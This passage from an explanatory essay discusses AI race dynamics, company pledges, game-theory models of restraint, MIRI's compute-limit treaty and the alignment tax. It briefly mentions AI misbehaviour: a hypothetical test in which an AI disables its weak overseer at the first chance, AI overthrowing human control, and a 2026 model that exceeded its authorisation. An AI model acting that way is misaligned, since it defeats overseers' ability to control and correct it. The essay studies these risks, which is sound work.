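His forecasts were moderate too. He thought that small and modest efficiency gaps might not require an international agreement. In a 2018 interview, he said he was very uncertain how feasible it would be to agree not to race to the bottom on safety, and how far any particular developer would go to avoid a catastrophe.

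He also argued against people more optimistic than himself. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, he expressed surprise at how often he encountered the view that social solutions are so robust that a very good technical solution is unnecessary. He rejected both that view and the idea that technical success or failure would make social solutions irrelevant.

### Asilomar and the principle of race avoidance

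At about the same time, other people in the field were asking developers to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that year on beneficial AI. The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", is that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. According to the institute, each of the 23 principles had the support of at least 90 percent of the conference participants.

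There was wide agreement that a race would be bad. But people who signed the principles did not commit to inspections or penalties, so the fifth principle was easy to support. A company could sincerely endorse it and still be unable to act on it alone without losing too much ground to competitors.

Conn (2017) collected reactions to the principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected cooperation among teams racing to release a product to be difficult and hard to police. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Conn observed that the Partnership on AI, an industry body, consisted mainly of Western organisations while Chinese companies were trying to catch up. She also asked how teams could review one another's safety work without giving away trade secrets, which is a small-scale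 version of the verification problem.

The psychologist Joshua Greene said that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only for somebody who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits. If he was right, developers could weaken the motive to race by agreeing to share the gains, even if they couldn't inspect each other perfectly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) later listed high trust and high shared gains among five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely.

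### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom judged that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but he worried about the period around the arrival of advanced AI. If developers share source code, scientific results and possibly information about their capabilities, the race may become closer. That would make it more likely that no developer could win while using a safety method that causes any delay or limits performance.

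Christiano's case for competitive alignment starts from the same situation. Bostrom adds that developers partly determine how close the race is by choosing what to publish.

He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, both for people alive now and for future generations. He was more doubtful about the benefits of openness about capabilities. This complicates verifying an agreement, because inspectors need to know what each developer can do, and if that knowledge reaches the other developers, it may intensify the race that the agreement was meant to calm.

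### The OpenAI Charter

Christiano's employer, OpenAI, committed to restraint in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

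OpenAI could keep this promise without a treaty and without knowing whether anyone else would do the same. If OpenAI did join the leading project, there would be one fewer competitor, which can reduce the danger according to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The leader could also spend more time on safety if OpenAI had been its closest rival.

But the promise covers only the easier case, because it doesn't apply if the leading project is careless, which worried Christiano most. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, when a lot of money might depend on the answer. And the promise doesn't require OpenAI to slow down if OpenAI is in the lead.

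Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. Clark (2018) applied similar reasoning to countries when he presented the newly published Charter to the US House of Representatives that April. He recommended policies to help the United States lead in AI and said that leading would let it coordinate the global response to the technology. A leader has more room to be careful and more influence over the terms of an agreement, but if every company and country tries to lead for that reason, they are racing each other.

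The Charter also limited openness in much the way Bostrom's analysis would support. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing over time, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Altman (2026) left the promise to assist a competitor out of *Our principles*, but expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

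## The case that AI development can be restrained

The doubts of 2016–2018 were mostly about incentives, since anyone who held back would lose ground to competitors. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people worried about AI had accepted this too quickly. She complained that they would spend a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She favoured slowing AI down only tentatively, but held more firmly that both projects deserve the same standard of ambition.

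### Whether racing pays

Grace started with a simple arms race. Two players each decide whether to build weapons, which costs one unit. A player with more weapons takes all the other's property, worth ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build, and both end up one unit poorer than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The game changes if building might destroy everything. Suppose that once anybody builds, both players lose ten units with probability *p*, and otherwise the arms race continues as before. A player who builds alone can then expect 9 − 20*p*, compared with zero if both hold back. If the other player is building anyway, joining in returns −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back. The best choice therefore depends on the risk:

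| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace worked through the case of a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, where each player should do whatever the other does. She made up the payoffs, and extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the price of the research. If a catastrophe means losing 100 units instead of ten, the risk above which a player should hold off if the other does falls from 45 to about 8 percent. The risk above which a player should hold off even if the other builds stays at 90 percent, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger.

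In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching what the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, used the idea in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country should rush if its rival is rushing. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a better position if humanity survives.

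If extinction has a value of zero and going slowly leads to a world halfway in value between one the country leads and one its rival leads, then rushing alone is the better choice only if the country values a world led by its rival less than about a ninth as much as one it leads itself. Some officials may believe that, but it is a much stronger view than preferring to win.

In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that announces that its rival will surely defect gives the rival a reason to defect.

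Grace also found a case where a player should go slowly even if its rival races. In her spreadsheet model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the value of one side's safety work carries over to the other. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player that puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race, but it does better than it would by racing, because the winner's system is then halfway to being fully safe. This strategy works only if the winner uses the safety research. A rival that cares mainly about speed will probably adopt only methods that barely slow it down, so the example is partly an argument for competitive alignment.

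These games undermine the idea that two well-informed rivals must race. They are less effective against Christiano's argument, which requires only one developer who underestimates the danger. With Grace's original payoffs, a developer who puts the risk at 5 percent will build AI regardless of what others do, even if the true risk is 60 percent. Carlsmith accepted that such a developer might not even want a treaty.

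Grace answered that beliefs can change. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow AI considerably, though she admitted she had little evidence. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, April 2026), she conceded that the companies were plainly racing, but still held that going fast was not clearly good even for the companies themselves.

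### Technologies that people held back

Christiano's argument also assumes that people find it hard to give up a profitable technology. Grace listed technologies that she thought had substantial economic value and that people had nevertheless slowed or avoided because of safety or ethics. Her examples include:

- nuclear power and fracking
- genetically modified food, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population
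- early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, which researchers suspended voluntarily before agreeing on guidelines that prohibited some of them
- cloning people and editing their genes
- geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate
- vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year while American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s

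She added that economic forces are often weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Human genetic engineering is perhaps her best example. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and she thought it would make them more competitive. When somebody in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him.

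But a country that engineered its children would wait decades for any advantage, and its neighbours would have that time to respond. Most of the other technologies on the list also give a defector little power over those who abstain. A country that rejects fracking pays more for gas, but it doesn't lose its share of the world to countries that accept it. The list is good evidence that societies will give up money for the sake of caution, but weaker evidence that they will do so when a rival could use the same technology to overtake them.

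Barnett and Scher (2025), who advocated a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cited the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but found no perfect precedent. Most banned technologies offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful to armies and businesses before the point at which progress has to stop. Data centres also have many harmless uses, so AI may need closer monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention had no effective means of verification, and as Carlsmith noted, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite it.

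### From one company to a treaty

Carlsmith distinguished restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that binds several. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its advantage to work on safety until the others catch up. It can also drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research that everybody can use. But burning a lead works only while the lead lasts, and dropping out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before.

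A government can impose rules on all the companies in its territory. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about this compared with international agreement. He would require companies to show a neutral third party that their next system is safe before they build it, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers.

No such authority exists across borders. MIRI once hoped that a careful developer would build a minimal system to stabilise the world, but it now wants governments to do this. Barnett and Scher of MIRI proposed preparing an "off switch" before anyone decides to use it. It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They thought that even people who saw no need for a halt could agree that humanity should be able to call one. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 goes further and describes a global halt as the only sufficient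 response.

The switch could begin with the United States, which might pause first, use its lead to negotiate, and show by what it gave up that it took the danger seriously. It would have to negotiate quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably give them a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point.

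Their draft treaty, also from MIRI, therefore aims to cover the whole world, with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that anybody may use to train a system:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

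The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally train an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, in the same way. Training that model took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

Governments would check compliance by counting chips. Training an advanced system takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site.

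A rough calculation shows why so few chips might be tolerable. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one. A cheater would have to combine many such clusters undetected.

Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules, and could then disrupt its AI projects. Carlsmith suggested that countries could deliberately put approved data centres where others could easily attack them. The threat of attack might reassure everyone, but carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

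Because the treaty leaves existing chips in use, a country that openly defected and expelled the inspectors could start training almost at once. If members had dismantled their chips and factories instead, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of present AI, but acknowledged that they might have struck the wrong balance.

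### Secret projects and better algorithms

A limit on computing power works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Carlsmith cited a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers paused and the halving continued, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would match their systems in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years.

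The treaty's limits would weaken at the same pace. After about four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, could produce what now takes 10^24. The 16 unmonitored chips that needed five years to reach the upper limit would do equivalent work in about two and a half weeks. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubted this was possible and thought it would be wrong anyway.

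So they would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

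Carlsmith expected a determined government to enforce such a ban fairly well at home. He was much less confident that the United States could verify it in China, or China in the United States. A research group needs far less equipment than a data centre, and any surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret groups would be frightening in itself. Without verification, the two countries might stop racing to build data centres but secretly keep racing to improve algorithms.

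How long a halt could last depends heavily on how much it slows this research. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a halt would leave them with less of it and fewer colleagues. If the halving time rose from eight months to two years, the secret project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would need 13 years to catch up. But a single discovery can undo years of enforcement. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven.

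Carlsmith guessed that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer. But he thought the difficulty with algorithms was a serious obstacle to a halt lasting decades, and might make one impossible. Scher and colleagues wanted the world to prepare for a halt of that length, since nobody knows how long alignment will take. They admitted that the treaty might not last that long, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and building superintelligence themselves.

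### Who would control the switch

A national regulator can forbid an AI system without owning one, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Carlsmith thought rival states would find it hard to keep regulation separate from development. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international body would have to see how it worked, and the United States would assume that Chinese staff would pass the details home. The countries might avoid the problem by sharing everything in one joint project, or one of them might become strong enough to impose its rules on the rest, but either solution would concentrate a great deal of power.

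A treaty with no procedure for approving new systems would avoid this difficulty. But Carlsmith expected fewer governments to sign it, and he wanted alignment research on real AI systems to continue during any pause. He preferred rules that apply again at each new level of capability over one long pause after which the race resumes.

Scher and colleagues accepted that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They considered the present course worse, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it if it is aligned. Barnett and Scher had rated the danger of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under a halt, the same as under light regulation and lower than in an American national project. These ratings are their own judgement and depend on many countries building the switch together. A halt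 imposed by one victorious country would be much more like the national project.

Restraint is a harder choice for a democracy that leads in AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the United States would give up its lead under MIRI's proposed treaty. Carlsmith thought people worried about safety had been too reluctant to admit that restraint might help authoritarian states catch up or even dominate.

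### What delay costs

If aligned superintelligence would cure diseases and make the world safer, some people will die if it is delayed. According to Carlsmith, Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for the sake of people now alive, developers should slow down by a few years at most. In Bostrom's model, even if superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone, waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers that risk by more than a person's chance of dying of something else that year.

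Carlsmith put the average person's yearly chance of death at about 0.75 percent, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. On these estimates, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thought the first few years of a pause would easily achieve this.

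The same figures make very long halts hard to justify when the risk from misaligned AI is small. At 0.1 percent a year, the risk from other dangers adds up to about 2 percent over twenty years. If the risk from misaligned AI were only 1 percent, a twenty-year halt would do more harm than good even if it removed that risk completely, assuming that safe superintelligence would have ended the other dangers. Carlsmith criticised advocates who call for restraint at such low levels of risk without asking how fast safety is improving.

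Grace doubted that the sacrifice would be so large, because narrower systems could still speed up medical research. She also thought that a delay of even a year or two could be valuable. Public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 was spreading, and a one-year delay might lead people to allow a longer one.

### How much delay Christiano expected

Christiano himself expected some restraint. In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture in December 2022, he predicted that developers would put 5 to 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, depending on how serious the danger looked. Alfour, who believed that developers were in a race to the bottom, expected 1 to 5 percent.

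Christiano also estimated how long concern about AI's risks would delay its development. He expected a delay of three to six months if the risks were significant but rather subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. He thought a longer delay would face institutional, political and social obstacles.

Christiano thought companies were not slowing down in 2022 because they believed, correctly in his view, that existing systems posed very little risk. More capable systems might change their minds. Researchers could place an AI under a deliberately weak overseer and show that it behaves well until it can disable the overseer, then does so on its first attempt. Other tests might show that a real system had some chance of overthrowing human control. Christiano thought such evidence would be enough to persuade DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to slow down. Alfour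 expected people to dismiss a laboratory demonstration because the system already in use seemed harmless.

This was more hopeful than Christiano's view in 2016, when he thought researchers would need very strong evidence that nobody could align such systems. But he still worried that companies might accept the danger, find it hard to fix or measure, and go ahead after a short delay. A delay of one or two years could let researchers finish a method that was nearly ready, but developers would still need a method that kept their systems competitive.

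### The record of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026). It also gave up the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

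These decisions were expensive, and they are evidence against the crudest version of the doubt, that a company in a race will never stop. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for them, since customers have little use for a model that goes beyond its instructions. The summer pause in training was also much shorter than the seven weeks that a top model typically kept its lead. Most importantly, OpenAI's decisions did not oblige any competitor to stop.

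Anthropic had already moved the other way in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic might still burn a lead, but it no longer promised to drop out of the race. Christiano's argument implies that a careful company will behave this way when its rivals are close.

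In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, so one company's public commitment brought in a rival, as the stag hunt suggests it can. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also supported restraint. But admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind does. Coordinating the pace would have tested the original premise, and that still depended on everyone else.

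Governments had not reached the missing agreement. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes."

The talks between the United States and China were more promising, because any treaty like MIRI's depends on those two countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported plans for a continuing dialogue and a channel to discuss AI incidents. Scher and colleagues had proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building because governments can take such steps before they are ready for a halt. The original premise would be seriously weakened if the two countries let each other inspect their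 data centres and kept to a common limit when either could have gained by breaking it, but by early October 2026 they had only agreed to talk.

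## Why alignment was thought worth solving even if coordination is needed later

Even governments that want a binding agreement may not reach one before somebody builds very powerful AI. A competitive method of alignment could let the world survive that AI without an agreement, but AI is unlikely to be the last technology that can destroy the world. If somebody later finds a cheap way to start an unstoppable plague, people will still need to coordinate.

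In *Handling destructive technology* (November 2016), Christiano accepted that solving alignment is just "delaying the inevitable" with respect to global coordination, but thought it would probably do a great deal of good anyway.

He was answering a dilemma in which alignment research seems to make no difference either way. If society learns to control destructive technology before AI arrives, nobody will build a dangerous AI system, and it won't matter whether researchers have solved alignment. If society never learns this, some later technology will destroy it whatever happens with AI.

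Christiano called this kind of control getting "our house in order", and set a demanding standard for it. One reader objected that rules strong enough to restrain people could still fail against a superhuman AI. Christiano replied that if the house were fully in order, nobody would build such an AI, so society would be safe even if switching one on would immediately destroy the world.

The dilemma leaves out a third case, in which society learns to coordinate after AI arrives but before the next technology of this kind. In that case, whether society survives long enough to do so depends on alignment.

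Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, gave a reason to expect another such technology. He thought technology may reach a point where one person, free to use an equal share of humanity's resources, could easily destroy the world, and he expected society to need significant changes to cope.

### The model

Christiano expressed the argument in rough algebra in the comments on Jessica Taylor's account of his disagreement with MIRI. *P*1 is the chance that society coordinates before anyone develops AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. *P*2 is the chance that society coordinates before the next hurdle, so *P*2 includes every case counted in *P*1.

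If nobody solves alignment, society survives only if it coordinates before AI, which has probability *P*1. If researchers do solve it, the result depends on what comes next:

- With no later hurdle, society survives for certain, so solving alignment is worth 1 − *P*1.
- With a later hurdle, society survives with probability *P*2, so solving alignment is worth *P*2 − *P*1.

Let *q* be the chance that society coordinates between the two hurdles if it failed to before the first. Then *P*2 − *P*1 = *q*(1 − *P*1), so a later hurdle multiplies the value of solving alignment by *q*, whatever *P*1 is. Christiano argued that *q* is at least one half, so a later hurdle can at most halve that value.

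With *P*1 at 0.2, solving alignment would be worth 0.8 if no other hurdle followed. A later hurdle reduces this as follows:

| *q* | *P*2 | Value of solving alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

These values are for a complete solution. A research programme that raises the chance of finding one by 1 percentage point would raise the chance of survival by 0.4 points if *q* is 0.5, and by 0.08 points if *q* is 0.1.

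Christiano's conclusion concerned only the value of alignment, and he agreed that later hurdles make other work, including work on coordination, more valuable. In the model, the value of each kind of work depends on the other. Raising *q* by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.8 points if researchers solve alignment, but has no effect if they don't, because society doesn't survive long enough to benefit.

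The model assumes that the second hurdle is always fatal without coordination. Researchers might find technical fixes for that hurdle and later ones, but repeated fixes are a poor substitute for coordination. Suppose *q* is 0.1 between each pair of hurdles, and researchers have an even chance of finding a fix each time. Once past the AI hurdle, an uncoordinated society would still have only about an 18 percent chance of ever coordinating, compared with 10 percent if it had just one more opportunity.

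### Whether one half is too high

Wei Dai thought that one half "seems really high". He read Christiano's essay as arguing only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helps them create destructive technology, and he didn't see how one half followed from that.

A simple calculation supports Dai. Suppose that in any short period coordination has probability *c* of arriving and the next hurdle has probability *h*, and that these rates stay constant. The chance that coordination comes first is then *c*/(*c* + *h*). If AI speeds up both by the same factor, such as ten, this chance doesn't change. It is one half only if the two rates were equal to begin with.

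| Rates before AI | Effect of AI | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both ten times faster | 50% |
| Equal | Hurdle ten times faster, coordination twice as fast | 17% |
| Hurdle four times as fast as coordination | Both ten times faster | 20% |
| Hurdle four times as fast as coordination | Coordination ten times faster, hurdle twice as fast | 56% |

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gave reasons to expect something like the second row. He worried about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that can end humanity and is cheap and easy to make and use. Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such recipes exist. Nobody knows of one yet, but superintelligent AI might quickly discover recipes that people would have taken centuries to find or never found. This applies to aligned AI too, because it would also speed up science.

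An aligned system might refuse to help someone make a weapon, but other people will have other systems, which might not refuse. Nielsen cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen concluded that people were learning to control nature much faster than they were improving their governments.

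He also gave the best reply he knew, which is that societies mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. On this view, they could use superintelligent AI to help them control DNA synthesis equipment, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and carry out police and intelligence work. Nielsen accepted that existing institutions had handled thousands of innovations this way, and he expected them to keep doing so for a while. But he doubted they could handle sudden jumps, which can surprise even experts. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

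In a postscript, Nielsen considered a longer stretch of history. To somebody in 5000 BCE imagining a world where each person had a thousand times as much destructive power, widespread destruction would have seemed certain. Instead, people developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. This is some evidence for a high *q*, but those institutions took thousands of years to develop, and the next hurdle after superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years.

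The value of *q* also depends on what the next hurdle is. Some scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, recently published a warning that immune systems might not recognise them, and publicly gave up the work before anyone had made one. But their main motive was curiosity, so they didn't have to give up much profit or military power. A technology that makes its owner richer would be harder to give up.

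Dependence on scarce materials helps too. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed that a very simple bomb was possible, yet as far as anyone knows no private group has built one, perhaps because fissile material is hard to get. Governments can guard a few enrichment plants much more easily than they can watch everyone who owns a computer. So *q* could be well above one half if the next hurdle needs large factories, but it is probably below one half if the hurdle needs only instructions and ordinary laboratory equipment.

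### Hurdles that unaligned AI could exploit

Dai was concerned about philosophical problems as well as weapons. He expected AI systems to face some that they would have to solve by a certain stage of technological progress, with permanent losses if they got the answer wrong. One is how merging systems should combine their owners' values. Another would arise if rival AI systems started using a new learning method that existing alignment techniques don't cover. Owners would then have to decide whether to adopt it before they understood how it would affect their own system's goals.

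Christiano treated these philosophical problems much like destructive technologies, because a society that can stop everyone from using a dangerous machine can also stop everyone from acting on a crude answer to a philosophical question. He considered destructive technologies the larger problem. He and Dai both expected some of those anyway, so he thought adding philosophical hurdles would mainly change when the next hurdle arrived.

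Dai's second objection was that unaligned AI systems would respond differently to destructive technology and to philosophical mistakes. Most of them would want to prevent a technology that destroys everything as much as anyone, because it would also destroy what they want, and they would only have to work out how. But they would gain from other people's philosophical mistakes. While aligned systems waited for people to decide how to merge or improve themselves safely, unaligned systems would have no reason to join a pact to wait.

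How much this lowers *q* depends on how much power unaligned systems hold. If people had solved alignment early and nearly everybody used the solution, the holdouts would be too weak to resist a pact imposed by the others. If unaligned systems controlled a third of the economy, they could probably refuse the pact. Competitive alignment would help by removing the commercial reason to build unaligned systems.

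Another participant doubted that unaligned systems would always be faster, because their goals could also be complicated and they might need as long as humans to work out what they wanted. Dai's objection is strongest for an AI with a simple, fixed goal.

Aligned systems might also find a way to postpone philosophical questions. Taylor suggested an AI that puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, acquires as much power as it can, and after a hundred years asks them what to do next. They could answer some questions and leave the rest for another century. Such an AI would need to understand security, but it wouldn't need to settle deep questions about human values.

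Dai replied that the box would be an attractive target, that attack is generally easier than defence, and that the AI would have to stop every attack. Christiano thought that guarding the box should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on messages from outside. Dai pointed out that an AI can copy itself, compare the copies and move to safer machines, which people in a box can't do. Christiano saw this as a temporary weakness that would end once computers could run emulations of the people inside.

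If postponement works, many philosophical hurdles stop being urgent and Dai's second objection becomes much weaker. But postponement doesn't help with problems that nobody recognises in time. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai later hoped that AI advisers might explain neglected safety problems to decision-makers, but many of these problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI will bring hurdles sooner more than it helps people notice them, and *q* will be low.

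### Whether postponing a disaster makes it worse

In Christiano's model, failing at the second hurdle is exactly as bad as failing at the first, so gaining time never does harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, questioned that assumption for safety work in general. They imagined a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and fails more destructively the more powerful it is, then safety measures that delay the first failure make things worse.

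The model can include this by giving survival a value of 1, a catastrophe at the AI hurdle a value of 0, and a catastrophe at the later hurdle a value of −*d*. Solving alignment is then worth (1 − *P*1)(*q* − (1 − *q*)*d*), which is positive only if *q* is greater than *d*/(1 + *d*). That threshold is about 9 percent if *d* is 0.1 and 50 percent if *d* is 1. For a climber who is certain to fall, *q* is zero, so any positive *d* makes the delay harmful.

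But Christiano was worried about a catastrophe that permanently ends human control of the future, and it's hard to see how a later catastrophe could be much worse. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might kill her. If unaligned AI could already do the maximum damage, *d* is close to zero. It may even be negative, because several more generations could live good lives before the later catastrophe.

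The argument has more force against work that prevents smaller disasters. Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and humanity could survive many of those. Suppose that an accident on this scale would frighten governments into cooperating and raise *P*1 from 0.2 to 0.6, and that solving alignment would prevent it. With *q* at 0.5, society would then have a 60 percent chance of survival with or without alignment. With a lower *q*, its chance would be better without alignment. But the accident would have to come early enough and stay small enough, and governments would have to draw the right lesson from it. That is a lot to rely on when the alternative is to solve alignment.

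Cappelen and colleagues also doubted that help from AI would keep people safe, even if AI strengthened safety and destruction equally. When the two are evenly matched as they grow, chance will sometimes put one ahead, and the later destruction gets ahead, the more damage it can do. Christiano's model avoids this problem by treating coordination as permanent once achieved. If an arrangement instead had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

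## The alignment tax, and whether to reduce it or pay it

The more developers give up by staying in an agreement, the harder it is to keep them in it. Researchers call this sacrifice the alignment tax, meaning everything a developer loses by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Besides money, the reference entry on the online forum LessWrong includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance.

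### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, had estimated part of the alignment tax. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every corner and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25 percent chance of success. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By this estimate, if the careless project needs one year, the careful one needs at least 18 months, and if the careless project needs ten years, the careful one needs at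 least twelve.

He argued mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free software, at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it doesn't explode. Engineers who don't know which part will fail have to strengthen every part. A careful AI project might have to build monitoring tools, avoid large networks that nobody can inspect, and wait for people to approve major decisions.

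These comparisons make some delay very plausible, but they don't establish how long it would be for AI. Even at Yudkowsky's minimum, a careful project would need a six-month lead to finish at the same time as a careless one that takes a year, whereas in 2026 a top model typically kept its lead for only about seven weeks.

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a practical reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. The entry places the real tax somewhere in between. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could be less than zero, because alignment might also make a system more useful. Developers would then align their systems out of self-interest.

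### Paying the tax or reducing it

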